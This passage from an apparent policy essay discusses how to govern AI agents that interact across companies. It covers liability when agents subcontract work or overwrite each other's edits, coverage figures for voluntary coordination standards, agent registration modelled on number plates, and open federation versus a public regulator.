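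Suppose the haulier's agent passes the job to a second haulier, whose lorry never arrives. The warehouse can show which agent it hired and what that agent agreed to do. It may know nothing about the second haulier, because A2A does not require an agent to disclose how it gets the work done. The warehouse would probably claim against the first haulier and leave it to pursue the second. This works if every company in the chain can be identified and can pay.

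Responsibility for harm from a conflict is harder to assign. When two companies' agents overwrite each other's edits, both may have acted within their permissions. One could blame the second agent, which used an old figure, or the database owner, which accepted the edit. The owner could have prevented the error with one version check. Without that check, every agent's developer would have to write a separate safeguard. Making the owner at least partly liable would therefore encourage owners to add the check, but they might respond by blocking outside agents.

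A signed record can prove what an agent sent, but current agent standards do not settle who is liable for the result. Courts, legislators or the parties to a contract have to decide that.

### Whether joining can be compulsory

The standards are voluntary, and a shared layer needs many members before it can prevent most conflicts. If the layer can detect a conflict only when both agents have registered their plans, it covers 81 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9) when 90 per cent of agents have joined, and 25 per cent when half have joined.

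| Agents that have joined | Pairs in which both have joined |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 98 per cent |

The calculation assumes that members and non-members meet at random. Malicious agents are less likely to join, so the uncovered pairs may be more dangerous than the covered ones.

Private companies can require agents to adopt a standard before giving them access. A bank, for example, could refuse to deal with agents that have no verified principal. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way web browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection. Such pressure can spread a standard without any law, but only among agents that need those companies' services. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser and logs in with its user's password may look like a person, so a website that tried to block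 it might also block real customers.

A law could go further by requiring agents to be registered. States already require cars to carry number plates linked to their owners, and Chan and colleagues use plates as a model for identifying agents. To keep the identity of the person behind an agent private, a trusted body could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the agent could prove that a real person is behind it without revealing who. Even so, a general duty to register would burden hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a state could use the register to watch them. Someone running an open-weight model at home or in another country could also ignore the requirement.

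A narrower duty would apply only where agents can do serious harm, such as in payment systems or electricity networks. Operators of these systems already check who connects to them, so they could refuse unregistered agents. This would leave most of the internet uncovered but would be much easier to enforce.

### Open federation or a public authority

In an open federation, many organisations run their own parts of the layer and follow common rules. The best argument for it is that the technology changes too fast for legislation. Ghumare wrote that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A was wrong in its details by August 2026. A regulator that had written the 2025 version into law would have required companies to use outdated software. Federation has also reduced some duplication, as when IBM merged its protocol into A2A. It works across borders and avoids giving one government or company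 control over which agents may act. If each member runs its own service, one member's failure is less likely to stop the others, unless they all use the same software.

Federation members have mostly agreed on standards that help them do business. Everyone gains from a common message format, but a company that would lose its place in a queue or pay a fine under a rule has a reason to oppose it or leave the federation. Members may also agree on rules that benefit them at the expense of outsiders, such as customers who face higher prices. The case for a public authority is that it can compel unwilling companies to take part, hear complaints from non-members, and set penalties that offenders can't avoid by leaving.

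Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three settings, which help show where each argument applies. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. At each step, a single organisation can apply fewer controls, and Reid and colleagues find some gaps that even voluntary coalitions cannot close. They make no policy recommendations, but the case for involving a public authority is strongest where those gaps exist.

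An authority could regulate the coordination layer without running all of it. It could require every agent in a sensitive system to have a principal who answers for it, and let companies choose how to prove this. It could also accept an industry's own rules, as the FAA did with the drone operators around Dallas. But it would still need enough technical staff to recognise bad rules, and it would have power only in its own country, while an agent can run on a server anywhere.
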